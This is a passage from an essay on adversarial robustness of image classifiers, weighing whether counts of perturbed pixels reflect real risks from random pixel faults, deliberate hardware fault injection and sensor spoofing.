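Defenders of few-pixel tests reply that large changes to a few pixels happen in practice. Croce and Hein write that faint changes to every pixel "seem not to model perturbations which could actually occur". Zhong and Liu give stickers on road signs and broken pixels in LED screens as real examples. Stickers are a poor example for the reasons above, but faulty pixels fit the definition closely. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work in which radiation affected a single pixel of a camera sensor.

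A high count guarantees that an image can withstand a few accidental pixel faults, but a low count doesn't mean that such faults are likely to flip its label. If an image has a count of 5, no four dead pixels can flip its label, wherever they are. But a CIFAR-10 image can have a count of 2 because of a single pair among its 523,776 pairs of pixels. Two pixels that fail at random would hit that pair about once in half a million times, and they would flip the label only if they also failed with damaging values. The share of random faults that flip the label is a better measure of the risk from wear and dirt.

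An attacker who deliberately causes hardware faults is closer to the one in the spoofing argument. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes how few-pixel attacks could identify which stored values are worth disturbing. In its example, the one-pixel attack selected ten sensitive pixels in a picture of a horse, and a simulation of every bit flip in those pixels found 19 that led to a wrong label. If each fault must be aimed separately and precisely, an image that needs ten faults is harder to spoof than one that needs two.

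### When effort follows the count

The count tracks effort when attackers must work separately to control each dimension, for example by breaking into individually protected sensors or causing separate hardware faults. It can also apply to text. Gilmer and colleagues exempt one earlier study of spam filters from their criticism because it realistically justified limiting the number of changes.

The work needed to take over a sensor need not be exactly the same for every sensor. Suppose it ranges from 2 to 5 days, and an input has a count of 10. Every successful attack needs at least ten sensors, so it takes at least 20 days of work. Some set of ten sensors is enough, so the attack that requires the least work takes at most 50 days. If the work per sensor ranges from one hour to one year, the count gives almost no information about the total, and the defender should look for the successful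 set that requires the least work instead of the smallest set.

The count doesn't measure resistance to spoofing when one point of access controls many values. If one password controls 20 of a factory's 50 sensors, falsifying all 20 takes the attacker no more effort than falsifying one, so an input with a count of 20 may be as easy to spoof as an input with a count of 1. The defender should then count passwords instead of sensors. The pixel count is likewise a poor measure of effort against somebody who can replace a whole image file, because they control every pixel and their remaining work is finding a change that succeeds.
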